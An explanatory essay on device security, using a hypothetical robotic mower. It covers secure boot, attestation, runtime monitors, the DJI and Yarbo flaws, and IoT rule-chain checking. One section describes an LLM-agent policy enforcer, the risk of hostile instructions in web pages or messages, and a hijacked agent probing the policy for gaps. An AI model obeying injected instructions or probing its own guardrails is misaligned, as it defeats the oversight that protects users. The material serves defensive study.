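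DJI also pointed out, correctly, that it had always encrypted the connection. But encryption only protects messages from people who intercept them, and the broker was delivering these messages to Azdoufal as a legitimate recipient. A smaller flaw, which did concern authentication, let Azdoufal open his own Romo's camera feed without entering the camera's PIN.

Because the main flaw was on the servers, DJI could fix it without owners doing anything. But its first patch, on 8 February, did not reach every server. On 10 February, DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the problem. About half an hour later, the reporter watched thousands of vacuums appear on Azdoufal's map. A second patch that day fixed the remaining servers.

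### Starting and updating genuine software

Nobody altered the software on those vacuums, but an intruder who can alter a device's software has less need of a token, because he can remove the program that checks tokens. Secure boot is the usual protection against this. When the mower powers up, its processor first runs a small program stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. This program computes a hash of the bootloader, the software that starts the operating system. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes.) The program then uses the maker's public key, fixed in the chip, to check the maker's signature on that hash. If the signature is valid, the bootloader runs and checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the mowing program. If any check fails, the mower halts startup or loads a spare copy.

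Updates need the same check before installation. The maker signs each new version with a key that it doesn't store on the mowers. The mower downloads the file, verifies the signature and writes the new version to a spare section of memory, so a power cut during the update doesn't leave it without working software.

A signature alone does not stop an intruder from installing an old version of the firmware, because the old version has a valid signature too. Yarbo's firmware 2.3.9 contained administrator credentials that are now public, and the company's later security update is version 3.13.11. If a mower accepted any signed version, someone able to reinstall 2.3.9 could restore the old credentials.

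Rollback protection prevents this with a counter in the chip that can only go up. Each release carries a security number, which the maker raises when it fixes a serious flaw. The mower rejects any release whose number is lower than the counter. It should advance the counter only after the new version has run properly, or a faulty update could leave it with no software it is allowed to start.

This protection prevents owners from going back to last year's version, even if it mowed better. After a bad update like CrowdStrike's, the maker may have to reissue the old code under a new version number, and owners must wait for it. A valid signature also doesn't mean that an update is an improvement. Yarbo's own updates restored the original administrator password after owners had changed it.

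### One attestation exchange

Secure boot takes place inside the mower, and the cloud service doesn't see the result, so a hijacked mower could report that all is well. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet engineering document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how a device can give a remote party better reason to believe its reports. The document separates three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier assesses that evidence, and the relying party uses the verdict to decide what the device may do.

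The preparation happens during start-up. Before each program runs, the one before it computes its hash and adds it to a protected record. A common rule for doing this is:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(next program))

H is the hash function, m is the measurement so far, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. Software can extend this record but cannot overwrite it, so in practice only the same programs, loaded in the same order, produce the same final value. Each program must be measured before it runs, because a malicious program that ran first could supply a false hash.

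A complete exchange then has five steps:

1. The verifier sends the mower a fresh random number, n, as a challenge.
2. The mower's protected chip reads the measurement, m.
3. The chip signs both values together, s = Sign(private key, n ‖ m), and the mower returns m, s and its certificate.
4. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that n is the number it just sent, and compares m with a reference value, the measurement that the approved firmware should produce.
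5. The relying party, here the cloud service, receives the verdict and decides whether to give the mower full access, offer it only an update, or disconnect it.

The random number stops a hijacked mower from replaying an answer recorded before it was hijacked. The signature stops it from looking up the correct measurement and sending that. The certificate stops it from passing the challenge to an uncompromised mower nearby and returning that mower's answer, because the other mower's certificate has a different serial number.

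A mower usually contains more than one computer. If the main board attests only to its own software, the evidence covers the navigation software but not the blade controller's firmware. Birkholz and colleagues address this by having one lead component collect evidence from the others and send it on.

They also describe attestation in the opposite direction, where dangerous equipment requires evidence from whoever wants to control it. A mower could require proof that a command came from an unmodified copy of the maker's app. A similar rule at DJI might have blocked Azdoufal's homemade program, but the broker's permissions would have stayed just as broad for anyone who could make the real app send the same requests. The rule would also have stopped an owner from harmlessly steering his own vacuum with a game controller.

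### What the root of trust must protect

All these checks rely on the root of trust, a small component made of hardware or fixed code. Some of its contents must stay secret, while the rest can be public as long as nobody can change it.

| What it holds | Protection needed | What happens if the protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| The mower's private key | Nobody can read or copy it | Another machine can pose as this mower and sign false evidence |
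| The maker's public key | Nobody can replace it | An intruder installs his own key, and his firmware passes every check |
| The first start-up program | Nobody can alter it | It can skip all the later checks |
| The version counter | It never goes down | Old firmware with known flaws runs again |
| The start-up measurements | Nobody can overwrite them before the next restart | Altered software shows a genuine fingerprint |

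The maker's private signing key is missing from the table because it should never be on a mower at all.

Even the maker can't change fixed code, so a flaw in the first start-up program lasts as long as the chip, which is a good reason to keep that program very small. A thief can also take a mower from a garden and open it at leisure. Some chips resist this kind of attack better than others, but giving each mower a separate key limits the damage even when an attacker breaks into the chip.

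Each program on the mower can measure the next, but nothing on the mower measures the first one. The verifier normally relies on an endorser, such as the chip's manufacturer, to vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. Attestation gives the maker's server better information for that choice, but the server still has to accept the endorser's claims about the first program without checking them.

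### Authentic software that cheats

In September 2015 Volkswagen said that its diesel deception affected 11 million cars worldwide. Software in the cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and limited pollution during it, but the cars polluted far more on the road. The software was Volkswagen's own, so secure boot would have allowed it to start, a signed update could have delivered it, and attestation would have confirmed that each car was running exactly what Volkswagen had released.

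*Systems Computing Challenges in the Internet of Things* (Alur, Berger and colleagues, 2015) used the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning about connected devices. It defined cheating as any action that intentionally misrepresents a product's behaviour to deceive regulators or consumers. It predicted, in the month of the scandal and without data on start-ups, that they would be more tempted to cheat because they have less of a reputation to lose than Volkswagen. It proposed cheap and effective auditing, including ways to inspect a product's source code.

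Attestation becomes more useful once such an audit exists. An outside auditor could read the mower's source code, build the firmware from it and publish its measurement. The exchange described above would then show whether the mower in a particular garden runs the audited version. If only the maker supplies the reference value, the company that writes the software also decides what counts as correct. The auditor still has to find any cheating code in the source, which may be written to behave well during tests, as Volkswagen's was.

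These checks also miss bad behaviour that nobody intended. The planner that drifts towards mowing at dusk runs on unaltered firmware, and the change is in the data it learned in this garden. If the maker included that data in the measurement, every mower would produce a different value each week and no reference value would match. Attestation that leaves the data out still covers the learning program, but it can't detect a change in what the program has learned.

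### What can change after start-up

Another gap is that secure boot checks software only when a device starts. A device could have started with genuine firmware, passed every check, and been running Mirai an hour later. After infecting a device, Mirai disguised its name in the list of running programs and deleted its downloaded file, so it existed only in working memory and did not survive a restart.

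Requesting attestation more often doesn't necessarily help. The random number in each challenge proves that the signature is new, but the signed measurement may date from start-up, so a verifier that sends a challenge every minute could receive the same measurement each time. To detect changes made after start-up, the device would have to measure programs again while they run, which is difficult because their working memory changes constantly in normal use.

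Restarting the device every night would have removed Mirai and allowed a new measurement. But the factory password would still have worked, so the next infected device to scan that address could have reinfected it. Hardware can force a restart to recover a device whose software would block one, but the device can be infected again if the vulnerability remains.

### How many devices have these protections?

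Nobody seems to have published a representative count of consumer devices with secure boot, unique credentials or attestation. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from individual products, and it overrepresents failures because working secure boot rarely gets reported.

Shared credentials are still in use ten years after the Mirai botnet. Yarbo, for example, had one shared password in its robot firmware and another in its phone app. GCVE's *Hardcoded credentials in Yarbo robot firmware* (2026) lists every firmware version up to 2.3.9 as affected by the first, and NIST's *CVE-2026-10557 Detail* (2026) lists the second with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

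Security practice seems to vary between brands. According to Digitpatrox, South Korean government agencies reported in 2025 that one Dreame robot vacuum had a flaw that could let hackers watch its camera live, and that models from Ecovacs and Narwal could expose users' photos. Samsung and LG received high marks, and a Roborock did fine. These findings cover access to cameras and photos, but not which of the vacuums had secure boot.

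Certificates are a weak substitute for a count. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* lists three security certifications for the Romo, including one to ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices. It gives no dates, so the vacuum may have been certified before or after the flaw came to light. Chips with a root of trust have been available for years, and an industry scheme called PSA Certified has assessed them since 2019. Its lowest level is based on a questionnaire, a document review and an interview, while its highest, first awarded in 2024, is for chips with strong resistance to physical attack. But a mower maker can buy a certified chip and leave secure boot off.

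Attestation is the hardest safeguard to assess from outside. DJI and Yarbo don't mention attestation or secure boot in their public accounts of the repairs, but their products may still have them.

### The layer on the mower

The composite mower should leave the factory with its own key and certificate, start only signed firmware, and refuse any version numbered below its anti-rollback counter. Before the cloud service passes on a command, it should check that the mower's serial number belongs to the account and that the account may give that kind of command. An engineer's account could then read diagnostics but not turn the blades unless the owner had approved the session. Yarbo has announced a similar system that requires user approval before each remote diagnosis and logs who connected, when and why. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026)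 criticizes the company for keeping its remote tunnel instead of letting owners remove it.

These measures still leave the permission check in the cloud service, where one intrusion could defeat it. The mower could instead store the public key of the owner's phone when the two first pair, with the owner standing beside the machine. The phone would sign each command together with a fresh number from the mower, and the mower would check the signature itself. An intruder in the cloud could then delay or block commands but not forge them, unless they could also send the mower new firmware. An owner who lost her phone would have to walk out to the mower to pair a new phone, which seems a minor inconvenience.

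Attestation provides less control over a mower than over a laptop that needs access to an office network. If the mower fails the check, the cloud service can warn the owner and stop relaying commands. But it can't stop the blades of a mower that navigates by itself and no longer responds to its maker's commands.

If the mower's maker goes out of business, secure boot can prevent software repairs, because the mower still rejects firmware without the maker's signature and nobody is left to sign a fix. The maker could deposit its signing key with a custodian, but anyone who stole it could sign firmware for every mower. Alternatively, a switch inside the casing could let the owner install a new key. A thief who opened the casing could do the same, but only to one mower at a time. For a garden machine, the switch looks like the better choice, provided that no remote command can operate it.

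## Limits on what one device may do

A mower with its own key, signed firmware and a clean attestation record can still drive over someone's foot. Those checks establish whose program is running, but they don't restrict what the program does with the wheels and blades. That requires behavioural constraints, which limit a device's physical states or actions no matter who gives the order. Together, they define the safety envelope, the set of states and actions within which the device must stay. The composite mower's envelope might have four rules: the blades stop when a wheel leaves the ground, the speed never exceeds 0.5 metres per second, the mower can always stop before it reaches an obstacle, and it never crosses the edge of the lawn.

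### Where to put a limit

A maker can enforce a rule in hardware, on a second chip, in the main program or through training. The mower's main software, or an intruder who has taken it over, can change some of these far more easily than others. The table starts with the hardest to change.

| Kind of constraint | Example on the mower | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical interlock | A lift switch that cuts the blade motor's power while a wheel is off the ground | Someone with tools at the machine |
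| Separate safety controller | A second chip, with its own distance sensor, that can brake the wheels | New firmware on the second chip |
| Software rule | The lawn boundary and mowing hours in the main program | An update, or a command with administrator rights |
| Learned preference | The route planner's tendency to keep away from people | More training, or just more weeks in the same garden |

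Physical interlocks are the hardest limits to change, but also the crudest. An interlock blocks a dangerous action unless a switch registers that a physical condition holds. A lift switch on a robot mower cannot tell a child tipping up the mower from a wheel crossing a molehill. A trained planner might, but its training does not set a firm limit. Suppose the planner gains one point for each square metre cut and loses five for passing close to a person. It will then pass close to a person whenever doing so lets it cut at least six more square metres. A true constraint would forbid this regardless of how much more grass the mower could cut.

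A separate controller gives less protection against intruders if it is wired so that the main board can rewrite its firmware, because an intruder who controls the main board can then remove the limit. In the petrochemical plant attacked with the Triton malware, the safety controllers were separate machines, but the intruders still reached them through the network. A mower maker can prevent remote rewriting by making the safety chip accept new firmware only while someone presses a button inside the casing, but the maker can then no longer repair that chip remotely.

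If Makris is right that a remote command can release the Yarbo's emergency stop, then its red button is a software rule, although most owners would take it for an interlock.

### A small monitor for a large planner

The route planner is the hardest part of the mower to trust, because it keeps learning. Runtime assurance lets a maker use such a program without first proving it safe. A well-known version, the Simplex design, combines the untrusted planner with a small monitor and a simple backup controller. On the mower, they might repeat these steps twenty times a second:

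1. The planner proposes a command, such as "forward at 0.5 metres per second".
2. The monitor calculates where the mower would be if it followed this command until the next check and then braked.
3. If the mower would stay inside the safety envelope all the way to a standstill, the monitor passes the command to the motors.
4. Otherwise the monitor discards the command, and the backup controller stops the blades and brakes the wheels.

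The guarantee comes from the second step. A state is recoverable if the mower can brake from it without leaving the envelope. The mower starts in its dock, which is a recoverable state, and the monitor approves only commands that lead to another recoverable state. The backup can therefore always stop the mower safely, however bad the planner's proposals are. This assumes that the sensors are accurate, the monitor runs on time and the brakes perform as calculated.

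This leaves engineers with much less to prove. Testing can't establish that a program as large as the planner is safe, but engineers can examine every path through a monitor of a few dozen lines.

Engineers first used runtime assurance for aircraft, satellites and spacecraft, according to *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* (2024), a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. They have increasingly tried it on autonomous vehicles as costs have fallen. The paper warns that the conventional design protects individual machines and may fail when several work together.

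A designer also has to decide when the planner regains control of the motors. If it regains control as soon as the path is clear, a faulty planner can drive the mower at the same person every few seconds. It seems reasonable to let the mower resume by itself after it has avoided a flowerpot, but to require a person to restart it after it has hit something or someone has lifted it.

### The stopping distance

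The rule about obstacles needs a number. A mower moving at speed v travels v·t during the delay t between the sensor reading and the moment the brakes engage. It then needs a further v²/2a to stop, where a is its deceleration. At 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², this gives:

v·t + v²/2a = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225 m

So the monitor's rule is to reject any command that would leave the mower moving at 0.5 m/s with 22.5 centimetres or less of clear ground ahead. In practice the maker would add a margin for sensor error. The monitor can also turn the formula round to find the highest safe speed for a given clear distance d:

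v_max = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2ad)

With 10 centimetres of clear ground, the limit is about 0.29 m/s, so the mower can still trim close to a wall if it slows down as it approaches.

A bumper alone cannot enforce this rule, because it detects an obstacle only on contact. Even if its switch engaged the brakes instantly, the mower would need another 12.5 centimetres to brake to a stop.

The result is only as good as the values the maker puts into it:

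| Conditions | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s on flat, dry grass | 0.225 m |
| The same on wet grass that halves the braking | 0.35 m |
| 1 m/s on flat, dry grass | 0.70 m |
| 0.5 m/s with a child running towards the mower at 1 m/s | 0.925 m |
| 0.5 m/s down a 5-degree slope | 0.96 m |

The slope matters because gravity cancels about 0.85 m/s² of the assumed braking. At six degrees, this mower would not stop. Real mowers may well brake harder than 1 m/s², but on a slope, a monitor that assumes flat ground would still approve commands it should reject. The maker has to base the limit on the weakest braking the mower will ever have, or fit a tilt sensor and let the monitor adjust the limit.

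### Crystal: five seconds' warning for a drone

A mower can stop within a second and is usually harmless standing still, but a drone that switches off its motors falls, so a monitor that reacts at the last moment may be too late. In *Crystal (ball)*, Etigowni, Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues tried to give the operator more time by predicting unsafe states before the drone reaches them.

Before the flight, the operator defines the safety properties, such as a maximum vertical acceleration. Crystal then analyses the flight program's machine code to determine which motor commands the program would issue for each range of sensor readings. A model of the drone's physics predicts the readings those commands would produce. Crystal can chain this analysis with the model to explore what the drone might do over the next few seconds.

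The number of possible futures grows quickly. If the program could take three paths in each control cycle, it would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible futures after ten cycles. Crystal avoids checking them all by regularly reading the drone's actual state and dropping every future that can no longer happen.

When Crystal finds that the drone could enter an unsafe state, it asks the operator what to do. The operator can make the drone hover, change a value in the flight program or load a safer program. Crystal stores the answer and applies it only if the drone enters that state. If the operator doesn't answer in time, Crystal takes a default action chosen before the flight.

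Etigowni and colleagues ran the predictor, Crystal, on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, inexpensive computer, and tested it with a 3DR Solo, a commercial four-rotor drone. They wrote malware that sharply reduced the drone's thrust during landing, and Crystal predicted the crash about five seconds before it happened. Four other attacks disturbed the drone's estimate of its orientation, made it drift, or changed its altitude or position, and Crystal warned the operator each time.

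The prediction used two models because neither worked well in all conditions. A physics-based filter was more accurate in smooth flight, while a neural network was better in violent manoeuvres, when the filter's average error in the drone's heading was about five times as large. The filter took 56 milliseconds on average to predict five seconds of sensor data and the network took about 390, so both left most of the five seconds for a response.

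Of all the types of reading, the heading had the highest false positive rate, at 0.41%. That may be too high if the check runs often. If 0.41% were the rate per check, ten checks a second would produce a false alarm about every 24 seconds, and most operators would stop reading the alarms.

The results support early warning better than automatic rescue. The paper claims that Crystal restored safe operation, but its descriptions of the five attacks end with a warning to the operator. The attacks are case studies of malware that the researchers wrote, so they give no detection rate for attacks designed to evade Crystal.

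Crystal's position in the drone is also a weakness. It is meant to run on the main processor, which handles communication with the outside world, and it assumes that the operating system and firmware are trustworthy. An intruder coming in over the network would reach that processor before the flight controller. If he took it over, he could switch Crystal off first. This is a reason to put the mower's monitor on the chip with no network connection.

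### Rules for machines that follow spoken instructions

An owner may soon tell a robotic mower, "Mow the front lawn, but leave the daisies." A language model could turn that request into a plan, but no engineer could have written a rule about those daisies in advance. *Sapien* (2026) addresses a similar problem for software agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a file system or an email account.

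Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that one task. A separate enforcer then checks every tool call and blocks any call the policy does not allow. Because the policy is already set, hostile instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads later cannot loosen it.

As in Simplex, an untrusted program proposes actions and a separate component checks them, but here the rules also come from a language model. If the same model writes the rules and steers the agent, one misunderstanding of the request can lead to errors in both, much as programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes in separate programs.

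*Sapien* returns each denial to the agent instead of interrupting the user, and the agent can then try something else. This spares users a stream of alerts, but it also lets a hijacked agent probe the policy for gaps without the user noticing. A mower should at least log denials where its owner can see them.

To protect a mower, the design would also need a backup controller that can actively stop the machine. Blocking a command is safe for many software tasks. If the enforcer blocks an agent's attempt to delete a file, for example, the file stays where it was. But if a monitor blocks the command "turn left", a moving mower carries straight on, possibly into the person it was about to avoid.

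### Devices that write their own policies

Researchers were working on devices that write their own rules before language models became common. Much of this work came from a military research programme called DAIS, in which IBM and several universities worked with British and American defence laboratories. Each army in a coalition has its own rules, its equipment changes constantly, and a device in the field may have no connection to headquarters.

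Conventional device policies have the form "when this event happens, if this condition holds, take this action". A policy for the mower might be "when rain starts, if the mower is away from its dock, return". Verma, Calo and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Policy model for Autonomic Management*, objected that somebody has to predict future conditions and write the rules in advance. They wanted devices to have more freedom while still meeting requirements for consistency and compliance.

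In the generative approach described in *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (2019), people provide objectives and the device writes the detailed rules. A policy generator, which can be a set of templates or a formal grammar, determines what kinds of rule the device can write, using the attributes of the equipment around it. When conditions change, the device uses the same generator to write new rules. If conditions go beyond anything in its training examples, it may need new examples and a revised generator.

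A mower's grammar might contain a single sentence pattern, "do not mow when [reading] is [above or below] [value]", where the reading can be light, rain, slope or battery charge. After poor results on a few evenings, the mower could add the rule "do not mow when light is below 50 lux". It could not add a rule that raises its speed limit, because the grammar can only express conditions for not mowing.

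This suggests that a mower can safely combine self-written rules with a fixed envelope by taking only actions that both allow. Its own rules can then remove options but never add any. In the worst case, they forbid every action and the mower stays in its dock.

Two later results help show how practical this is. Verma, Bertino and colleagues (2018), in *The Generative Policy Approach for Dynamic Collaboration in Coalition Environments*, built a simulation in which devices wrote their own access rules from high-level human guidance. DAIS's *Policy Generation for Edge Devices in Coalitions* describes a demonstration in which devices in an unfamiliar setting learned how to behave from others nearby, without a connection to a central server. People could inspect the grammar behind the learned rules, which is an advantage over a neural network. But a mower that copies nearby devices will also copy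 their mistakes, and the programme says the software still needed hardening before military use.

Calo's *Research Challenges in Dynamic Policy-Based Autonomous Security* describes generative policies as "validated, consistent and conflict free". These properties are worthwhile, but a set of rules can have all of them and still be harmful. For example, a rule that a robotic mower must always mow at dusk may conflict with no other rule, yet following it could injure animals that are active then.

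The group addressed the danger directly in the 2018 paper about Skynet, the computer system in the Terminator films that turns against humanity. Calo and colleagues presented it at a computing conference in Vienna. They accept that military AI has many benefits and treat the danger as a problem of device management, asking how people should manage intelligent systems that manage themselves and determine their own policies. The abstract says the paper discusses mechanisms that "could be used" to keep such systems from becoming malignant, and it reports no experiment. The paper is therefore mainly an early statement of the problem by people who were building the technology, rather than evidence that any particular mechanism works.

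### When the envelope is wrong

Even a perfect monitor can only enforce the limits it has been given, based on the sensor readings it receives. If a mower's lift sensor sticks, the monitor will let the blades spin while the mower is tilted.

Crystal's software could detect malware that fed false readings to the flight program, because it received the true readings separately from the firmware. But Etigowni and colleagues exclude attacks that forge the sensor data itself, since the flight program may then behave exactly as intended on false information. A mower maker can reduce this problem by using two different kinds of sensor, such as a lift switch and a tilt meter, and stopping the blades if the sensors' readings conflict. The maker can also wire the lift switch so that the blades turn only while current flows through it, so a broken wire stops them.

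**A harm nobody foresaw** is harder to guard against. The mower whose planner drifts towards mowing at dusk breaks none of the four rules in the envelope. It stays on the lawn, keeps to the speed limit and can always stop before any obstacle it detects. The hedgehog dies because the camera does not detect it and no rule forbids mowing in low light.

A designer can respond by listing what the mower may do and forbidding the rest, as network administrators do with connections. The envelope would allow mowing only in conditions the maker has tested, such as daylight, dry grass and slopes below a certain angle. This prevents many unforeseen harms, but only those that arise in untested conditions. It also makes the mower less useful, and owners who find it idle on a grey afternoon will look for a way to disable the rule.

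A rule can also block the action that an emergency requires. Suppose the mower traps a child's sleeve under a wheel. The backup controller stops the blades and brakes the wheels, which is the right response in almost every other case. But the wheel has to roll back to free the sleeve, and the monitor rejects every movement because the child is touching the mower, which makes the clear distance zero. Similarly, an electronic door lock with a rule never to open at night without a code could trap people in a fire.

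An emergency override in software invites abuse, because anyone who can declare an emergency can lift the limit. If a child is trapped under a robotic mower, a hand-operated lever that releases only the wheels would let someone free the child, and a remote attacker could not use it. The blades can stay locked because the rescue doesn't require them to turn. A designer should therefore decide in advance which rules can be overridden.

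### DJI withdraws its no-fly zones

The makers in these cases were all trying to keep their limits in place, but DJI, the Chinese drone maker, deliberately removed one. It had introduced geofencing around airports in 2013 and added more zones in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crashed on the White House lawn. DJI's drones compared their satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user through the app, and would not enter restricted airspace (Fortune, 2015).

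On 13 January 2025, DJI ended this blocking in the United States, after making similar changes in parts of Europe the year before. DJI (2025) announced that it would replace its own data with official data from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and that the former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots who approach one now get an alert, which they can dismiss, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025).

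DJI had respectable reasons. The operator is legally responsible for the flight, and an FAA spokesperson confirmed that the agency does not require manufacturers to include geofencing. benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* reports that the old zones on DJI's own maps sometimes prevented take-off in Europe where flying was legal. Since January 2026, DJI drones with an official European class mark have used only the official maps.

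The company's other argument, quoted by Newsshooter, is that the system had "always been an educational – not an enforcement – tool". This argument is weaker, because the system also stopped drones from entering some zones.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). He cited "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, though the article gives no figures. He was most concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

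DJI's policy chief pointed to Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight, as a tool for enforcing the existing rules. But pilots can switch it off on models under 250 grams. One such drone damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles the week before the change. Engadget cites the collision as an example of the danger, but it happened under the old system, so it is better evidence of gaps in the blocking than of the effect of removing it.

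A good warning may keep an ordinary pilot from straying near an airport by mistake almost as well as a block would. A warning is useless against a hijacked drone because the intruder will dismiss it. Remote ID helps mainly after an incident, and it may lead the police to the drone's owner rather than the intruder.

Geofencing was a software rule, so DJI could withdraw it through its apps. Secure boot and attestation would have accepted the change because it came from the maker. A mower maker could loosen the lawn boundary in the same way, perhaps after complaints that mowers stopped short of the flower beds. One remedy is to make limits harder to loosen than to tighten. The safety controller could accept a lower speed limit from any signed update, but a higher one only while the owner holds down a button on the machine. The neighbour's children would still depend on the owner's judgement,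 which is a good reason to prevent both the owner's app and the maker's updates from overriding the lift switch.

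## Harm from devices acting together

A safety envelope covers one device, but some dangers arise only from a combination of devices. An open window or a switched-off burglar alarm is harmless while the family is in the kitchen. When the house is empty, the two together make it easier to burgle, even though neither device has broken its own limits. This combination can arise unintentionally from automation rules that different people in the household wrote at different times.

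### A false reading opens a window

Suppose the mower's owners have set up three rules:

- **Leaving:** when the last person leaves, lock the back window and set the house to "away".
- **Mowing:** when the house is set to "away", start the mower and switch off the garden motion alarm, which the mower would otherwise trigger.
- **Cooling:** when the indoor temperature rises above 28°C, unlock and open the back window.

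The husband wrote the cooling rule during a heatwave. His wife added the mowing rule a year later and assumed that the window is always locked when nobody is home. One morning, the following happens:

1. At 9:00 the last phone leaves the house. The leaving rule locks the window and sets the house to "away".
2. The change to "away" triggers the mowing rule. The mower leaves its dock and the garden alarm switches off.
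3. At 9:20 the room is at 21°C, but an intruder who has taken over the thermometer makes it report 35°C.
4. The cooling rule unlocks the window and opens it.

The mower is on its lawn, the window motor has moved at its normal speed, and 35°C is a plausible thermometer reading. The intruder never had access to the lock or the alarm. *SAFECHAIN* (Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao, 2019) calls this privilege escalation, in which someone who controls one device gains control of others through the rules that connect them. The paper reports a similar chain in the records of a real home with 85 devices and about 70 rules. A presence sensor that reported a family member's arrival would switch the house to "home", which disarmed the security cameras.

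The intruder may not need to forge a reading. Hsu and colleagues point out that devices also affect each other through the air in a room. Someone who controls a smart heater can warm the room until the cooling rule opens the window. A signature on the thermometer's message would not prevent this, because the reading is true.

### Searching for a path to a forbidden state

Model checking can find such chains before they happen. An engineer describes the house as a set of states and lists the events and rules, called transitions, that move it from one state to another. A program then searches for a path from the current state to a forbidden one.

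The example needs four yes-or-no facts: whether anyone is home, whether the window is open, whether the alarm is on, and whether the reported temperature is above 28°C. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The forbidden condition is an empty house with the window open and the alarm off. It covers two of the 16 states, because the reported temperature can be above 28°C or not.

The search starts with someone home, the window locked, the alarm on and a normal temperature. If everyone leaves and the temperature reading then rises, the house reaches a forbidden state in two events. If the reading rises first, the window opens, but the leaving rule locks it again when the family goes out. The cooling rule acts only when the reading crosses 28°C, so the window stays locked for the time being. An owner who tested the rules only in this second order would conclude that they were safe. The model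 checker tries both orders and prints the dangerous one step by step.

Letting the cooling rule open the window only when someone is home makes both orders safe, provided that every command arrives. If the window is open because the room is hot, the family leaves, and the lock command gets lost, the mowing rule still switches off the alarm. To prevent this, the mowing rule must wait until a sensor confirms that the window is shut.

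For this reason, *IotSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) included lost commands and failed sensors in its search. None of the apps it analysed checked whether a device had carried out its command. One app's description suggested that it unlocked the door only at the user's request, but its code unlocked the door whenever the house changed mode, including when the owner left.

### Why the number of states explodes

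Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and 30 give about a billion. If each of the 85 devices in that real home could only be on or off, the home would have 2⁸⁵ states, or about 4 × 10²⁵. Devices with numerical settings increase the number even faster. *SOTERIA* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) gives the example of a thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 levels, which together have 4,500 states.

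Checking also takes longer because the order of events matters. Nguyen and colleagues timed their checker on a system of five apps and ten devices. It took 6.61 seconds to check every sequence of six events, 50.9 seconds for seven, and 23.39 hours for eleven.

Checkers handle this by ignoring differences that don't affect the result. Grouping combines values that the rules treat the same way. The cooling rule treats 21°C and 22°C identically, so the checker needs only two temperature values, above 28°C and not above it. Pruning drops any device that cannot affect the forbidden condition, such as the kitchen radio. With both methods, the checker built by Hsu and colleagues verified 300 rules in under a second, whereas an ordinary model checker could take more than 15 minutes.

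### What four systems found

Most of the apps in these studies ran on SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform. Others were "if this, then that" rules from IFTTT, a service that links devices and websites. Soteria and IotSan check apps before they run. SAFECHAIN also does this, and repeats the check as conditions in the house change. IoTGuard, which Celik, Tan and McDaniel describe in *IOTGUARD*, works while apps are running. It adds code to each app so that the app needs approval from a separate server before it acts.

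| System | Tried on | Detections | Errors and limits | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | 65 SmartThings apps, 35 safety properties | 9 apps broke a property alone; 3 of 28 groups did so together | On test apps with 20 planted flaws, found 17 and gave one false warning | About 17 seconds to model an app with 180 states |
| IotSan | 150 SmartThings apps, 76 configurations | 147 violations, 12 of them from device or communication failures | Handles about 30 apps at once | Seconds to a day, depending on the number of events |
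| SAFECHAIN | Samples from 4,161 IFTTT rules | Found the planted chain in all 1,000 tests for each of two kinds of attack | No false alarms in its tests, given an accurate model of the house | Under 1 second for 300 rules |
| IoTGuard | 35 SmartThings apps and 30 IFTTT rules in a simulated home | Blocked 16 unsafe results; caught all 12 violations in a separate test | Must modify each app's code; some conflicts need the user's decision | 17.3% extra running time for one app, 19.8% for five |

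The detection counts can't be ranked against each other, because each team chose its own apps, configurations and definition of a violation. They also don't show how often these problems occur in real homes. IoTGuard was tested in a simulated home, and in the IotSan study 97 of the 147 violations came from configurations that seven student volunteers made for homes they did not run. Five of the seven students misconfigured an app that could control either a heater or an air conditioner by connecting it to both, so a hot day would have switched on the heating.

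Whether a state should be forbidden depends on the household. When Celik and colleagues asked SmartThings users about the apps Soteria had flagged, some defended them. An app that sounded an alarm when a flood sensor was dry looked like a mistake, but one user relied on it to know when his Christmas tree needed water. Another said lights flashing on and off in an empty house might make burglars think someone was home.

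Sensible rules can also conflict. A fire rule opens the water valve to feed the sprinklers, the leak sensor detects water on the floor, and a leak rule closes the valve while the fire is still burning. Because closing the valve would be right if a pipe had burst, someone has to rank the two rules in advance. IoTGuard can instead ask the user when the conflict occurs, but Celik and colleagues note that the user must be awake to answer.

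The systems also make different assumptions about intruders. Soteria's evaluation left out forged inputs. IotSan covers forged sensor events but assumes the devices' own software is trustworthy. SAFECHAIN lets any device marked as vulnerable report any value at any time, but limits other devices to a predicted range. It would therefore find the 35°C path in January only if someone had marked the thermometer as vulnerable. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing physical link, such as the one between heater and thermometer, can also hide an attack.

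SAFECHAIN also checks for privacy leaks. It runs two copies of its model of the house that differ only in a private fact, such as whether anyone is home, and searches for a moment when they differ in something visible from the street. If a rule turns on the living-room lamp whenever someone is in, a burglar can tell from the lamp whether anyone is home.

### A checkpoint outside the apps

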